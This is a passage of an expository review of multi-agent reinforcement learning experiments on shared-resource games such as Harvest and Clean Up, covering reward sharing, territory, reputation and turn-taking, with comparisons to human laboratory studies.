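The level can be solved exactly in simple games, but in a Markov game Willis and colleagues had to estimate it by training agents. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that directly adjusts an agent's policy in small steps based on its recent experience. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

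The experiments started with a single agent that kept all of its reward, and others were added one at a time until there were seven. In Harvest, groups of two to four sustained the stock in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the harvest collapsed because they quickly ate everything and nothing could regrow.

This fits the fact that each agent's share of the damage to the orchard shrinks as the group grows. But a larger group also puts more pressure on the same trees and is harder to coordinate, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

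Willis and colleagues then took the seven selfish agents and gradually lowered the share they kept. Starting from selfish habits made the test demanding, because the agents had to abandon a pattern that they had already learned. The average total reward at the end of training was:

| Share each agent keeps | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
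| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

The self-interest level for each game was estimated as the largest share at which the total was not statistically worse than the best total. It was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, where the exchange also gives agents a stake in cleaning.

At a share of 0.29, a Harvest agent keeps 29 percent of the reward from each apple it picks and gets about 12 percent of the reward from each apple another agent picks. It values its own apple about two and a half times as much as someone else's. The agents have to give away most of their reward, but they don't have to be indifferent to who gets the apples. In the orchard example, an agent holds back when *s* is below *k*/*n*. For seven agents, a threshold of about 0.3 would mean that each extra apple picked destroys about two apples of future growth,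 although the damage in Harvest varies from pick to pick.

The gap between the two games is less certain than it appears because it depends on the cut-off for significance. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value at a share of 0.29 was 0.06, so with the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would be the same as for Harvest.

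The threshold also depends on where the agents start. It takes more sharing to get agents out of a selfish pattern reliably than to keep them from falling into one. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned the game alone, groups learned to cooperate even at a share slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly.

Even cooperative groups of seven agents collected less in total than a single agent with the map to itself. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would be better off if one harvested, the other six stood idle in an empty corner, and they all shared the harvest equally.

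Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange on their own open version of Harvest. The return was 67 with no exchange and 70 when agents valued another agent's reward a quarter as much as their own. It rose to 283 at half, 393 at three quarters and 420 when they valued both equally. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, a weight of two fifths was enough to match the best total. Sharing rewards helped in both experiments, but the amount a group needed differed, so it isn't a fixed property of Harvest.

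The two groups also disagree about whether a lone defector gains. Willis and colleagues found that an agent did better by defecting, however many others cooperated. Guo and colleagues found that an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but better by defecting if some of them defected. In their version, one agent eating the last apples was enough to cut everyone's harvest severely. Each group trained its own cooperators and defectors, so part of the difference may come from how those agents behave.

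Agents trained to benefit only others can leave too many apples unpicked. Guo and colleagues also trained agents to aim for a split in which the others get all the reward. These agents left about 38 apples standing, compared with 24 for agents that shared everything equally, but their return was only 255. Some of them avoided picking apples so that others could have them, and a large stock benefits the group only if somebody harvests the growth.

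### A game that only looked like a dilemma

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Orange ones destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

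Reward exchange did not raise the group's total, even though red mushrooms look like the selfish choice, giving the eater 1 while green ones give it only 0.4. Willis and colleagues then mixed agents that ate more of the shared mushrooms with agents that ate fewer. The total was highest when one of the five agents defected. The researchers' definition of a social dilemma requires each additional cooperator to benefit the group, so the game does not qualify and has no self-interest level.

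When an agent eats a green mushroom, more green ones grow, and it later gets a share when others eat those. Eating green therefore benefits even an agent that cares only about itself. Agents that started in the full group of five didn't discover this because the benefit comes many steps later, and they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Agents that started alone and gained companions one by one did discover it.

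Poor results from selfish learners are weak evidence of a social dilemma, because the agents may have failed to learn behavior that was in their own interest. The evidence is stronger in Harvest, where total reward rose with each additional cooperator but defectors still earned more than cooperators.

### Whether newer learners recover

The collapse in Harvest has been easy to reproduce, but the recovery has not. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) saw all three phases in a single run with deep Q-networks (DQN), the type of learner that Perolat and colleagues used. When they switched to PPO, the agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even with prolonged training and under various settings.

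Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from recent experience. Once the agents strip the map in every episode, their recent experience no longer includes a healthy orchard. A DQN agent also learns from stored older experience.

This can't be the full explanation, because DQN agents don't always recover either. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten of them in Harvest in each of ten runs. The harvest peaked early at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, meaning that the agents picked their apples earlier and earlier in the episode. These agents could also tag one another, and they trained for more than 5,000 episodes, far past the point at which the group in the 2017 experiment had begun to recover.

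*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) shows a similar rise and fall for another type of independent learner. It also reports high equality for every method in Harvest, including those that used up the apples. These agents easily divided the harvest evenly, but doing so did not protect the stock.

In all the successful groups in these newer experiments, agents learned from more than their own harvest. Wu and Silva gave each agent a reputation between −1 and 1, based on what the others saw it do, and added this number to its reward at every step. An agent's reputation fell if it ate one of the last two apples in an observer's view or tagged an agent in good standing. Its reputation rose if it stopped next to one of those last apples without eating it. The harvest rose above 110 apples per agent, more than twice the level without reputation.

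Reputation is a very strong incentive in this design, since a perfect reputation earns an agent as much reward in one step as eating an apple. The researchers also supplied the rule against eating the last apples. The experiment shows that agents can learn to follow a conservation rule when breaking it reduces their reward, but it doesn't show them inventing one.

Caftory and colleagues trained five PPO agents on rewards assigned by a neural network. A program compared pairs of whole episodes and picked the one in which the group had collected more apples, and the network learned from these comparisons to assign a reward to each action. The agents avoided the collapse and harvested sustainably. In one of two versions of the method, the network assigned less reward to eating an isolated apple than to eating one with four neighbours, although the researchers had not given it the rule for how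 apples regrow.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also learned a reward from ranked episodes and combined it with each agent's own harvest. In their four-agent game, the group ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes instead of 25, and each agent collected about 23 apples instead of 17. The learned reward used hand-chosen features, such as the number of apples left and how many grew near each agent.

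Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, made seven PPO agents care about one another without letting them see each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and used its predictions to estimate how well the others were doing. In the best version, agents gave more weight to actions that seemed to leave the others better off than expected. The group collected twice as much as ordinary PPO agents and ate its apples four times later on average.

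A dislike of inequality had the opposite effect when agents could see each other's actual rewards. In this version of the game, firing the beam takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, so agents that disliked being behind had a reason to fire at those ahead. They either almost stopped harvesting or shot at one another, and the group's total reward averaged −1,935.

The largest harvests in this experiment came from agents that saw the others' actual rewards and were rewarded when the others did well. But almost all of the extra apples went to a single agent. The group scored worse than ordinary PPO agents on a measure that falls sharply when any agent is left with little. Although these apples are easy to split, restraint by most of the group can leave them to the one agent that keeps picking.

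## Making the same stock excludable with walls and guards

An agent that can keep others out of an orchard saves the apples it leaves unpicked for itself, rather than for whichever agent comes by next. In 2017, Perolat and colleagues changed the walls around the apples, but not the apples themselves, to test what happens when guarding becomes easier.

### The same apples behind different walls

Twelve agents learned together on each map, and all of them could tag. The apples lay in four regions. Each region had one entrance on one map and three on another, while a third map had no interior walls. An extra map kept the single entrances but had the apples in the top left region closer together, so they grew back faster there.

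Walls make the stock easier to guard, but any agent can still walk in through an unguarded entrance. A guard can cover a single entrance with its beam from one spot, but if there are three, it leaves two open whenever it turns to the third.

Rewards were more unequal on the maps that were easier to guard. To find out whether the same agent stayed ahead, Perolat and colleagues tracked the later rewards of the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes.

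| Map | Inequality | What happened to the early leader |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance per region, equal regions | High | Its lead eventually faded |
| One entrance per region, one richer region | High | Its lead lasted |
| Three entrances per region | Low | It had no lasting lead |
| No interior walls | Low | It had no lasting lead |

The leader was the agent that first learned to shut the others out. The others could probably catch up on the equal map by learning to hold regions of their own, but on the unequal map a later learner could only hold a poorer region unless it drove the leader out.

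Agents also outnumbered regions three to one. If four agents each held one region and the other eight got nothing, equality would be 0.33 on the scale described earlier, however well the four looked after their apples.

Perolat and colleagues reported equality and individual rewards for these maps, but not how long the apples lasted. Their evidence that exclusion protects the stock comes from a different experiment.

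### Why a sole holder leaves apples standing

In that experiment, twelve agents shared the large open map, but only one could tag. It learned to control a small territory and drive the others away. It ranged over less of the map than they did and collected more apples. The trees in its territory generally stayed healthy, while the other eleven agents used up the stock on most of the map.

An agent that has a patch to itself bears the whole future loss from overpicking. In the invented five-spot patch, for example, leaving three apples unpicked and picking only the new growth is worth about 10 apples to a sole holder with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

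A guard's control is rarely complete. Suppose that at each step there is a chance *h* that an intruder gets in and strips the patch for good. If *g* is the number of new apples per step, leaving the three apples is worth about

*g* / (1 − 0.99(1 − *h*))

The 2017 regrowth rule gives a *g* of 0.1 for this patch. The slower rule in the later Melting Pot suite gives 0.05.

| Average time until a raid | Value under the 2017 rule | Value under the Melting Pot rule |
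|---|---|---|
| No raids | 10 | 5 |
| 200 steps | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 steps | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 steps | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 25 steps | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Eating the three apples now is worth 3, so under the 2017 rule the holder does better by sparing them if raids come less often than about once every 42 steps. Under the slower rule, raids must come less often than about once every 150 steps. A guard that lets raids through more often than this has the same reason to strip its patch as an agent on an unprotected patch.

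Slow growth leaves the holder time to guard, since it has only one apple to pick every ten or twenty steps. But Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent, because it needed an advantage to exclude the others. In the ordinary game all twelve can tag, so a guard has to hold its ground against agents that can remove it too. The experiment shows that a learning agent can discover territory and look after it, but not that a whole group will divide an open map into territories.

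### Rooms that one or two agents can defend

Leibo and colleagues made the walled maps into standard tests in their Melting Pot suite. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend, while in Commons Harvest: Partnership, it takes two agents to defend a room.

According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a guard that keeps the others out in the Closed version turns a hard problem with many agents into a much easier one with a single agent. The paper adds that agents learn to harvest sustainably more easily if they first learn to exclude others. Its tests therefore place trained agents inside the rooms at the start and bring in unfamiliar agents from outside. In some tests, the outsiders overharvest but never tag. In others, they do tag, and they harvest sustainably once they have taken a room.

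Two agents that share control of a room still face a small social dilemma, because each bears only half of the damage from picking an extra apple. Each would also prefer to harvest while the other stands guard.

Territory, another family of games in the suite, makes land the source of reward. Agents claim parts of the map by colouring them, and they can also destroy parts permanently. In one version, each agent starts in its own room, which suggests an obvious way to divide the map. An agent can gain ground by breaking into another's room, but anything it destroys on the way is lost to everyone.

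*SocialJax*, from 2025, allows a more recent comparison. Guo and colleagues trained groups of seven agents with the same learning method on Open, Closed and Partnership maps. Closed has two rooms with one entrance each, and Partnership has two entrances per room. They also varied reward exchange. The average returns were:

| Weight on another agent's reward, relative to one's own | Share of its reward each agent keeps | Open | Closed | Partnership |
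|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 14% | 420 | 338 | 342 |

Walls made almost no difference to purely selfish agents. They left only one or two apples on every map, so they evidently didn't hold the rooms well enough to protect the stock. The slower regrowth rule may be part of the reason, because it makes an imperfectly guarded patch less valuable. Other possible reasons are that the agents learned with PPO, which got stuck after a collapse in the experiments by Caftory and colleagues, and that they saw less of the map than the 2017 agents. All seven agents shared one neural network in the main runs, which might discourage some from becoming guards while others stay outside. But when Guo and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the learning curves were nearly identical.

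The walls mattered most when agents kept 40 percent of their rewards and shared the rest. At that level, the return in Closed was almost three times that in Open, with Partnership in between.

The orchard arithmetic may explain this. Suppose that picking an extra apple destroys 2 apples of future growth. An agent that keeps 40 percent of its reward gains 0.4 by picking it. On an open map, where all seven agents bear the loss equally, the agent loses 0.29, so it still has a net gain. If only three agents use a room, each bears more of the loss. The agent then loses 0.27 from its own smaller harvest and 0.13 from the rewards it gets from the other two, and the total of 0.4 cancels the gain. A completely selfish agent in the same room gains 1 and loses 0.67, so it picks the apple. By this reasoning, dividing the stock among smaller groups reduces how much reward agents need to share, even if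 no agent has a room to itself.

Closed was also more robust to defectors. A single defector was enough to cut everyone's harvest severely in Open, while Closed took more than one. After emptying one room, a lone defector had to find the entrance to the other and enter it.

The order reversed when agents valued everyone's reward equally, with a return of 420 in Open and about 340 on the walled maps. Agents with the same goal have no need for walls, which may only lengthen their routes to the apples. But unlike Perolat and colleagues, Guo and colleagues don't report matching the apples across maps, so the difference might come from the layout. Comparisons within a single map are safer. In Closed and Partnership, the agents came within 5 percent of their best return while still giving their own reward more weight than another's, but in Open they did so only with equal weights.

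A second entrance seems to remove some of the benefit. When agents aimed for the others to get all the reward, their returns were 310 in Closed, 255 in Open and 234 in Partnership.

### How people divide a shared screen

Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, had 33 groups of five students collect tokens worth one cent each from a shared grid of 1,000 cells, without talking to one another. As in Harvest, an empty cell was more likely to refill when more of its neighbours were full, and a bare grid stayed bare.

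In the first round, everyone could harvest anywhere. The groups emptied the grid in 82 seconds on average, then watched an empty screen for up to three minutes. Before the second round, Janssen and colleagues gave nine groups a private property rule, which assigned each person a fifth of the grid. Another 20 groups could vote for the rule, and nine of them adopted it. Each yes vote cost the voter 50 tokens. Four other groups kept open access without a vote. The second round lasted 330 seconds.

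| Second round | Tokens per person | Seconds until the grid was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that voted the rule down | 178 | 86 |
| Groups that chose private plots | 278 | 290 |
| Groups with imposed private plots | 289 | 319 |

Private plots raised the harvest by more than half, and the tokens lasted over three times as long. Groups that chose the rule did no better than groups that had it imposed on them, so the gain can't come only from cooperative groups choosing private plots. The harvest was still far below the roughly 660 tokens per person that Janssen and colleagues estimated a careful group could collect.

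Nothing stopped people from entering a neighbour's plot, and the computer detected only one theft in ten. The fine was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that, so until someone had been caught, stealing a token brought an average gain of half a token. People stole about 16 tokens each on average, mostly from just across the border, though 30 percent never stole any. They stole more when the neighbour's plot was fuller than their own. The plots helped despite the thefts, as people took a few tokens from the edges and rarely reached the middle.

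Open access returned in the third round. The groups that had voted for plots collected 1,002 tokens in total, compared with 892 in the first round, and took 138 seconds to empty the grid instead of 81. People who had voted for plots continued to harvest more slowly, while those who had voted against them took more. Among all groups that had experienced private plots, harvests were more unequal in the third round than in the first, with less restrained people benefiting from the restraint of others.

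In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) left the resource open in all three rounds but let participants talk face to face between rounds. (A TURF is a territorial use right in a fishery.) Groups that couldn't communicate used up the resource quickly. Those that could talk agreed informally to divide the space and harvest more slowly. People who had played with private plots before made more effective rules, though they tended to copy the plots they knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to reach the same level of resource use but devised more varied rules. The agents in Harvest have no comparable way to agree on a boundary before the game begins.

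People can also develop territorial habits without an agreement, depending on how the resource is spread out. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had ten participants control avatars that could forage and fight for food worth real money. The avatar that arrived first was more likely to win a fight when the food grew in patches. With evenly spread food, costly fights were rare and this convention did not appear.

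In both conditions, people could divide the food piece by piece. But a rich patch is worth fighting over, and a small group of avatars can contest it in one place. They can settle the fight by order of arrival, just as one robot has a reason to yield to another that always starts closer to the charging point. If food is spread evenly, an avatar that loses a fight can find as much elsewhere.

Unequal patches also affect which territories people choose. In *Territory in the State of Nature*, Adamson and Wilson (2024) built an economic model of how large and how exclusive people's ranges should be, then tested it in the laboratory. Participants mostly chose ranges close to the model's predictions. When the resources were symmetric and the players equally strong, their ranges overlapped less than predicted, keeping them further apart than their narrow interests required. When the resources were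 skewed, weaker players chose ranges inside those of stronger players more often than predicted. In Harvest, all the agents had the same abilities, but the one that first held the richer region still kept its advantage.

### Who gains and who loses from exclusion

One objection to walls is that they only move the harm onto the agents left outside, who can no longer reach an apple even though the group may harvest more. This objection is based on equality or on what the worst-off agent gets, and the maps of Perolat and colleagues support it on equality. The reply, based on efficiency and sustainability, is that open access ruins the orchard for everyone. The best support for this reply comes from the single tagging agent and the students with private plots.

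An invented example shows how both can be right. Twelve agents share four patches, each with five spots. An agent with a patch to itself can collect about 100 apples in an episode, while a patch that agents strip at the start yields 5.

| | Open and stripped | Four holders, no payments | Each holder pays two outsiders 2 apples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total apples | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Each holder gets | 1.7 | 100 | 96 |
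| Each outsider gets | 1.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Exclusion multiplies the total by 20, but eight agents lose the little they had. Everyone is therefore better off than under open access only if the holders give something back, and in this example 4 percent of their harvest is enough. Giving that up would satisfy someone who cares about the poorest agent but not someone who cares about the gap between agents, because equality barely changes. Agents in Harvest have no action for handing over apples. Reward exchange can have a similar effect, but SocialJax builds it into the rewards.

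Agents that can't tag may benefit from others that do. In the mixed groups that Perolat and colleagues tested after 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger helped the remaining taggers but hurt the non-taggers. This is probably because each tagger takes some agents out of play, which reduces harvesting from the trees. The result suggests that a tagger's gain need not come from the others, but these groups played on the open map, and an agent outside a well-guarded room gets no such benefit from the apples inside.

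Giving each student a plot avoided much of the conflict, because exclusion then protected the stock without leaving anyone landless. With twelve agents and four regions, several agents would have to share each region or use it at different times to get the same result. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that agents on the Closed map could in principle take turns harvesting and get just as high a total with less inequality. They note that this would require substantial trust, and that they had never seen agents learn it spontaneously. Taking turns also wouldn't have raised their main score, which averages the rewards of the agents under test regardless of how those rewards are divided.

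## Taking turns at shared upkeep in the Clean Up game

In Clean Up, apples grow only while a river some distance from the orchard is clean enough, and cleaning the river earns no reward. The apples are as easy to split as in Harvest, but the cleaning is harder to divide. Agents can take turns cleaning, each look after a stretch of river, or leave the whole job to specialists.

### How the game works

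Five agents share a map with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Eating an apple gives an agent a reward of 1. At each step, new waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river, until the river is saturated. Agents remove waste with a short-range beam, so they have to leave the orchard to clean. Cleaning makes more apples grow, and no agent can keep the others from eating them.

In the original game of 2018, Hughes and colleagues began each episode with slightly more waste than apples can tolerate, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used one version for artificial agents and a more forgiving one for people. The chance of regrowth per step depends on how much of the river is covered in waste:

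| River covered by waste | Agents' version | People's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| 45% | 0 | 3.4% |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

In the agents' version, any waste in the river slows apple growth, but people could leave the river uncleaned for a while without slowing growth, as long as the waste stayed below 30 percent.

McKee and colleagues used the human data to check that the game is a social dilemma. They counted a player as a cooperator in an episode if the player cleaned for at least 76 steps. The average number of apples each player ate was:

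| | The other four clean little | The other four clean a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **A player who cleans a lot** | 150 | 372 |
| **A player who cleans little** | 110 | 466 |

A player gains about 94 apples by leaving the work to four cleaners, but loses about 40 by joining four players who hardly clean. This resembles the contest between two robots over a charging point, where each does best by doing the opposite of the other. (These averages come from ordinary play, so they may also reflect differences in skill.)

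### What changes when players can see who cleans

McKee and colleagues had 120 people play in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and players saw only their own bar.

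For comparison, the researchers trained 120 artificial agents for each condition, each with its own neural network. They mixed the agents at random into groups of five during training, then tested 24 fixed groups over seven episodes. Each agent earned its apples minus a penalty for cleaning more or less than the rest of the group:

r = apples − α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here *c* is how much the agent has cleaned recently and *c̄* is the group's average. The weight α ranged from 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20, so an agent lost about 15 times as much by falling short of the average as by exceeding it by the same amount. McKee and colleagues treat this penalty as a motive to keep a good reputation. Past cleaning counts half as much after about 23 steps, so an agent can't rely on it for long.

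Identifiable agents received a reading of how much every agent had recently cleaned. Anonymous agents had the same penalty but poorer readings. The 2021 paper describes these readings as covering only agents within nine squares. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as heavily distorted by noise. The two papers report the same experiment, so the second isn't a replication of the first.

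| Average per group | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking in the river | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Territoriality in the river | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Identifiability raised the return by 78 percent for agents and 25 percent for people. The totals for people and agents aren't comparable, because people played longer episodes with faster-growing apples.

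Anonymous human groups earned 80 percent as much as identifiable ones and did 85 percent as much cleaning, so the conclusion in both papers that anonymous groups fail is too strong.

The identifiable condition gave people both recognisable partners and a running display of everyone's work, so it is also unclear which of these helped. A player could use the display just to judge whether the river needed another cleaner. But the participants' own answers support the reputation explanation. Their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

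Neither paper reports testing purely self-interested agents in the two conditions. The evidence that such agents fail comes from other experiments. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues found that selfish agents did badly in both Clean Up and Harvest, and the 2025 paper notes that most learning algorithms don't cooperate in Clean Up at all. Nobody has shown in this experiment whether selfish agents would do better if they could tell one another apart.

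### Turns or territories

To measure turn-taking, McKee and colleagues listed the order in which players entered the river. An entry gets a value of 1 if the same player also made the previous entry. The value falls to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 if one, two or three entries by others came in between, and to 0 if there were four or more. The turn-taking score is one minus the average value. For a long sequence with players A to E, it works out as follows:

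| Order of entry | Score |
|---|---|
| A, A, A, A … | 0 |
| A, B, A, B … | 0.25 |
| A, B, C, A, B, C … | 0.5 |
| All five in random order | about 0.59 |
| A, B, C, D, E, A, B, C, D, E … | 1 |

Individual groups varied widely. The examples in the two papers range from 0.24 to 0.85 for artificial groups and from 0.30 to 0.78 for human groups.

Both papers conclude that people and agents solved the problem by taking turns, although other solutions were available. The evidence is much stronger for the agents, whose average score of 0.75 is well above what a random order would give. The human average of 0.62 is barely above that level. The score also does not measure how long a player stays, so a brief visit counts as much as a long shift.

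Groups that took turns more also earned more, among both people and agents. In a statistical analysis by McKee and colleagues, turn-taking accounted for about 47 percent of the gain from identifiability among agents and 29 percent among people. But the researchers didn't assign any group to take turns, so groups that cooperate well for other reasons may also rotate more.

The territoriality score is one divided by the average number of different players that visit each square of river in use. When players were identifiable, that average rose from about 1.7 to 2.4 for agents and from about 2.4 to 2.8 for people. Players therefore didn't respond to identifiability by claiming separate stretches of the river. Part of the change may reflect more cleaning, since players who visit the river more often are more likely to visit the same squares.

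Hughes and colleagues (2025) suggest that turns are easier to discover than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others can see that the river will soon fill up unless one of them takes over. Apples become scarcer shortly afterwards, so a learner can connect the two events. Five agents wandering at random are very unlikely to discover territories, because they would all have to stay within small, separate areas. People don't start by moving at random, but video games may have taught them to explore the whole map. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

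### When a specialist does better

Agents that exchange rewards can divide the work differently. Willis and colleagues published recordings from one of their five training runs with seven agents. Before reward exchange, three agents cleaned at the start of the episode, left to harvest once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples had stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples. At least two agents must clean at once to reduce the waste in this version, so the full-time cleaner presumably still had help.

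In a hypothetical game, five agents play for 1,000 steps. One agent can keep the river clean, and each agent in the orchard picks an apple every ten steps. Walking between the river and the orchard takes 20 steps. At each change of shift, the old cleaner stays until the new one arrives. Each of them misses two apples while walking, so the group loses four.

| Length of a shift | Changes of shift | Total apples | Average per agent |
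|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (one specialist) | 0 | 400 | 80 |
| 200 steps | 4 | 384 | 77 |
| 50 steps | 19 | 324 | 65 |
| 25 steps | 39 | 244 | 49 |

The group harvests the most when one agent does all the cleaning, but that agent gets nothing while the other four get 100 apples each. If the agents take turns in five long shifts, the harvest is only 4 percent smaller and each agent gets 76 or 78 apples. With short shifts, they waste much more time walking. Rotation therefore loses little of the harvest when shifts can be long and the walk is short. Specialisation has a larger advantage if cleaning takes practice, since a full-time cleaner would get better at it.

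A self-interested agent has no reason to keep cleaning unless it receives a share of the harvesters' reward. Reward exchange gives it that share. Suppose seven agents each keep a quarter of their reward, which is within the range at which Clean Up groups cooperated, and six of them pick 100 apples each while the seventh cleans. The cleaner ends up with 75 and each harvester with 87.5. Without the exchange, the cleaner would get nothing, so it would do better to clean only until the apples grow back and then join the harvest. The agents in the first recording behaved much like this.

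Earlier, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* that groups with fixed roles earned about twice as much as groups whose roles kept changing. They used a large map with ten agents, where several agents have to clean at the same time. They argue that each change of role breaks up a team of cleaners that has learned to work together.

However, the two kinds of group also used different learning algorithms, which could explain some or all of the difference. Li and colleagues added their method for learning roles to two other algorithms, and both improved. This is a fairer test of whether roles help, but in the original versions of those algorithms, most agents picked apples and left the river dirty. The improvement therefore suggests that stable roles are better than widespread free-riding, but it is weaker evidence on whether they are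 better than an orderly rotation. Li and colleagues expect changing roles to do better in some tasks, such as those where the work changes, and they acknowledge that fixed roles can be unfair to the agents that earn less.

The unfairness persists in newer experiments. Mohamed and colleagues found in 2026 that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. They also tried giving each agent a running record of how well everyone had done in past episodes, and giving less weight to an agent's own gains if it had been ahead. They report the effect for Escape Room, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever before others can leave. With the record, agents shared the lever-pulling instead of always leaving it to the same ones.

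This suggests combining the two arrangements in Clean Up by having the agents take turns cleaning, each for a whole episode. In the invented example, the group would still collect 400 apples per episode, and each agent would get the same total over five episodes. But the agents would have to remember whose turn it was, and the first cleaner would have to trust the others to take theirs.

A drop in the number of cleaners can mean that a group has specialised or that more of its members are free-riding. Guo and colleagues distinguish the two by the total waste the team removes. When they tested language models, some teams removed as much waste with fewer cleaners and maintained their returns, while others removed less and earned less.

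### Why being ahead and being behind matter differently

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues tried another built-in motive, adapted from an economic model in which people dislike unequal outcomes. An agent loses some reward when it has recently earned more than others, which the researchers compare to guilt, or less, which they compare to envy. Unlike the reputation penalty, this one depends on how many apples agents collect rather than how much work they do.

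In Clean Up, groups of five agents that disliked being ahead cooperated much better than selfish agents, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Disliking being behind did not improve cooperation. In Harvest, by contrast, disliking being ahead helped only a little, but a single agent that disliked being behind was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

The difference comes from what each game requires. An agent that is ahead in Clean Up can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others, and it soon discovers this by trial and error. An agent that is behind can fine those ahead of it. This narrows the gap, but it doesn't clean the river or teach the fined harvesters to clean.

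In Harvest, an agent only has to stop picking at the right moment. A fine for overpicking discourages the action that does the damage. The penalty for being ahead is a less reliable guide, because who is ahead depends on which agents happen to be near apples, and this changes quickly.

Hughes and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for large groups. Suppose that *x* of *N* agents cooperate, and that in the short run a cooperator earns *C* and a defector earns the larger amount *D*. A defector is then ahead of the group's average by (*D* − *C*)*x*/*N*. If it loses *w* for each unit by which it is ahead, it ends up with

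D − w(D − C)x / N

This is less than *C* once the share of cooperators exceeds 1/*w*. With *w* = 2, defecting stops being worthwhile when more than half of the group cooperates. A dislike of being ahead can therefore sustain cooperation but can't start it. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning in Clean Up already produces several cleaners, while in Harvest the agents first learn to overpick. Punishment by agents that are behind, by contrast, only works when there are defectors to punish.

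Both motives have drawbacks. Groups that relied on a dislike of being ahead needed many agents with that dislike, because the other agents could exploit them. In Harvest, agents lost huge amounts of reward to fines, and this happened again in the later experiment by Mohamed and colleagues.

Hughes and colleagues also found that the penalty for being ahead no longer helped in Clean Up when they delayed it. Selfish learners struggle to connect eating an apple now with a dirty river many steps later, and with an immediate penalty they don't have to.

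But a penalty based only on past rewards can misjudge an agent that has just cleaned the river, because the agent looks poor even though apples will soon grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had their agents estimate both one another's rewards, which they could not see, and how well each of the others was likely to do next. In Clean Up, these agents produced more than inequality-averse agents that saw the actual rewards, and their worst-off member got more than twice as much.

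### How much comes from the built-in motive

How a group divides the cleaning depends heavily on what the researchers add to the agents' rewards. The reputation penalty directly discourages specialisation. If one agent did all the cleaning, it would be above the average and lose a little reward, while the other four would be below it and lose much more. Even long shifts would be penalised, because an agent in the orchard loses half of its credit for past cleaning every 23 steps. These agents shared the work, as the penalty would lead us to expect.

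The penalty doesn't determine how the agents share the upkeep. Five agents could contribute equally by each looking after a fifth of the river. They took turns instead, which is better evidence about the game itself, or about what is easy to learn in it, than about the penalty.

Agents that dislike being ahead are penalised for having more apples than others, but this gives a cleaner no reason to hand over its job. This may be why two agents did most of the cleaning in the 2018 experiments. Reward exchange encourages agents to raise the group's total reward regardless of who does the work, and an agent that specialises in cleaning can do this well. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports a similar split within a single method. Valuing others' rewards led agents to contribute to the public good, while valuing equality led them to do so mutually.

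The information an environment gives agents also matters. The identifiable and anonymous agents had the same reputation penalty, but the group return was 604 with good information about who cleaned and 339 with poor information. Hughes and colleagues (2025) argue that most other built-in motives shouldn't depend on identity in this way, because an agent can compare its reward with the group's without knowing who earned what. Testing agents with those motives under both conditions would show whether this is true.

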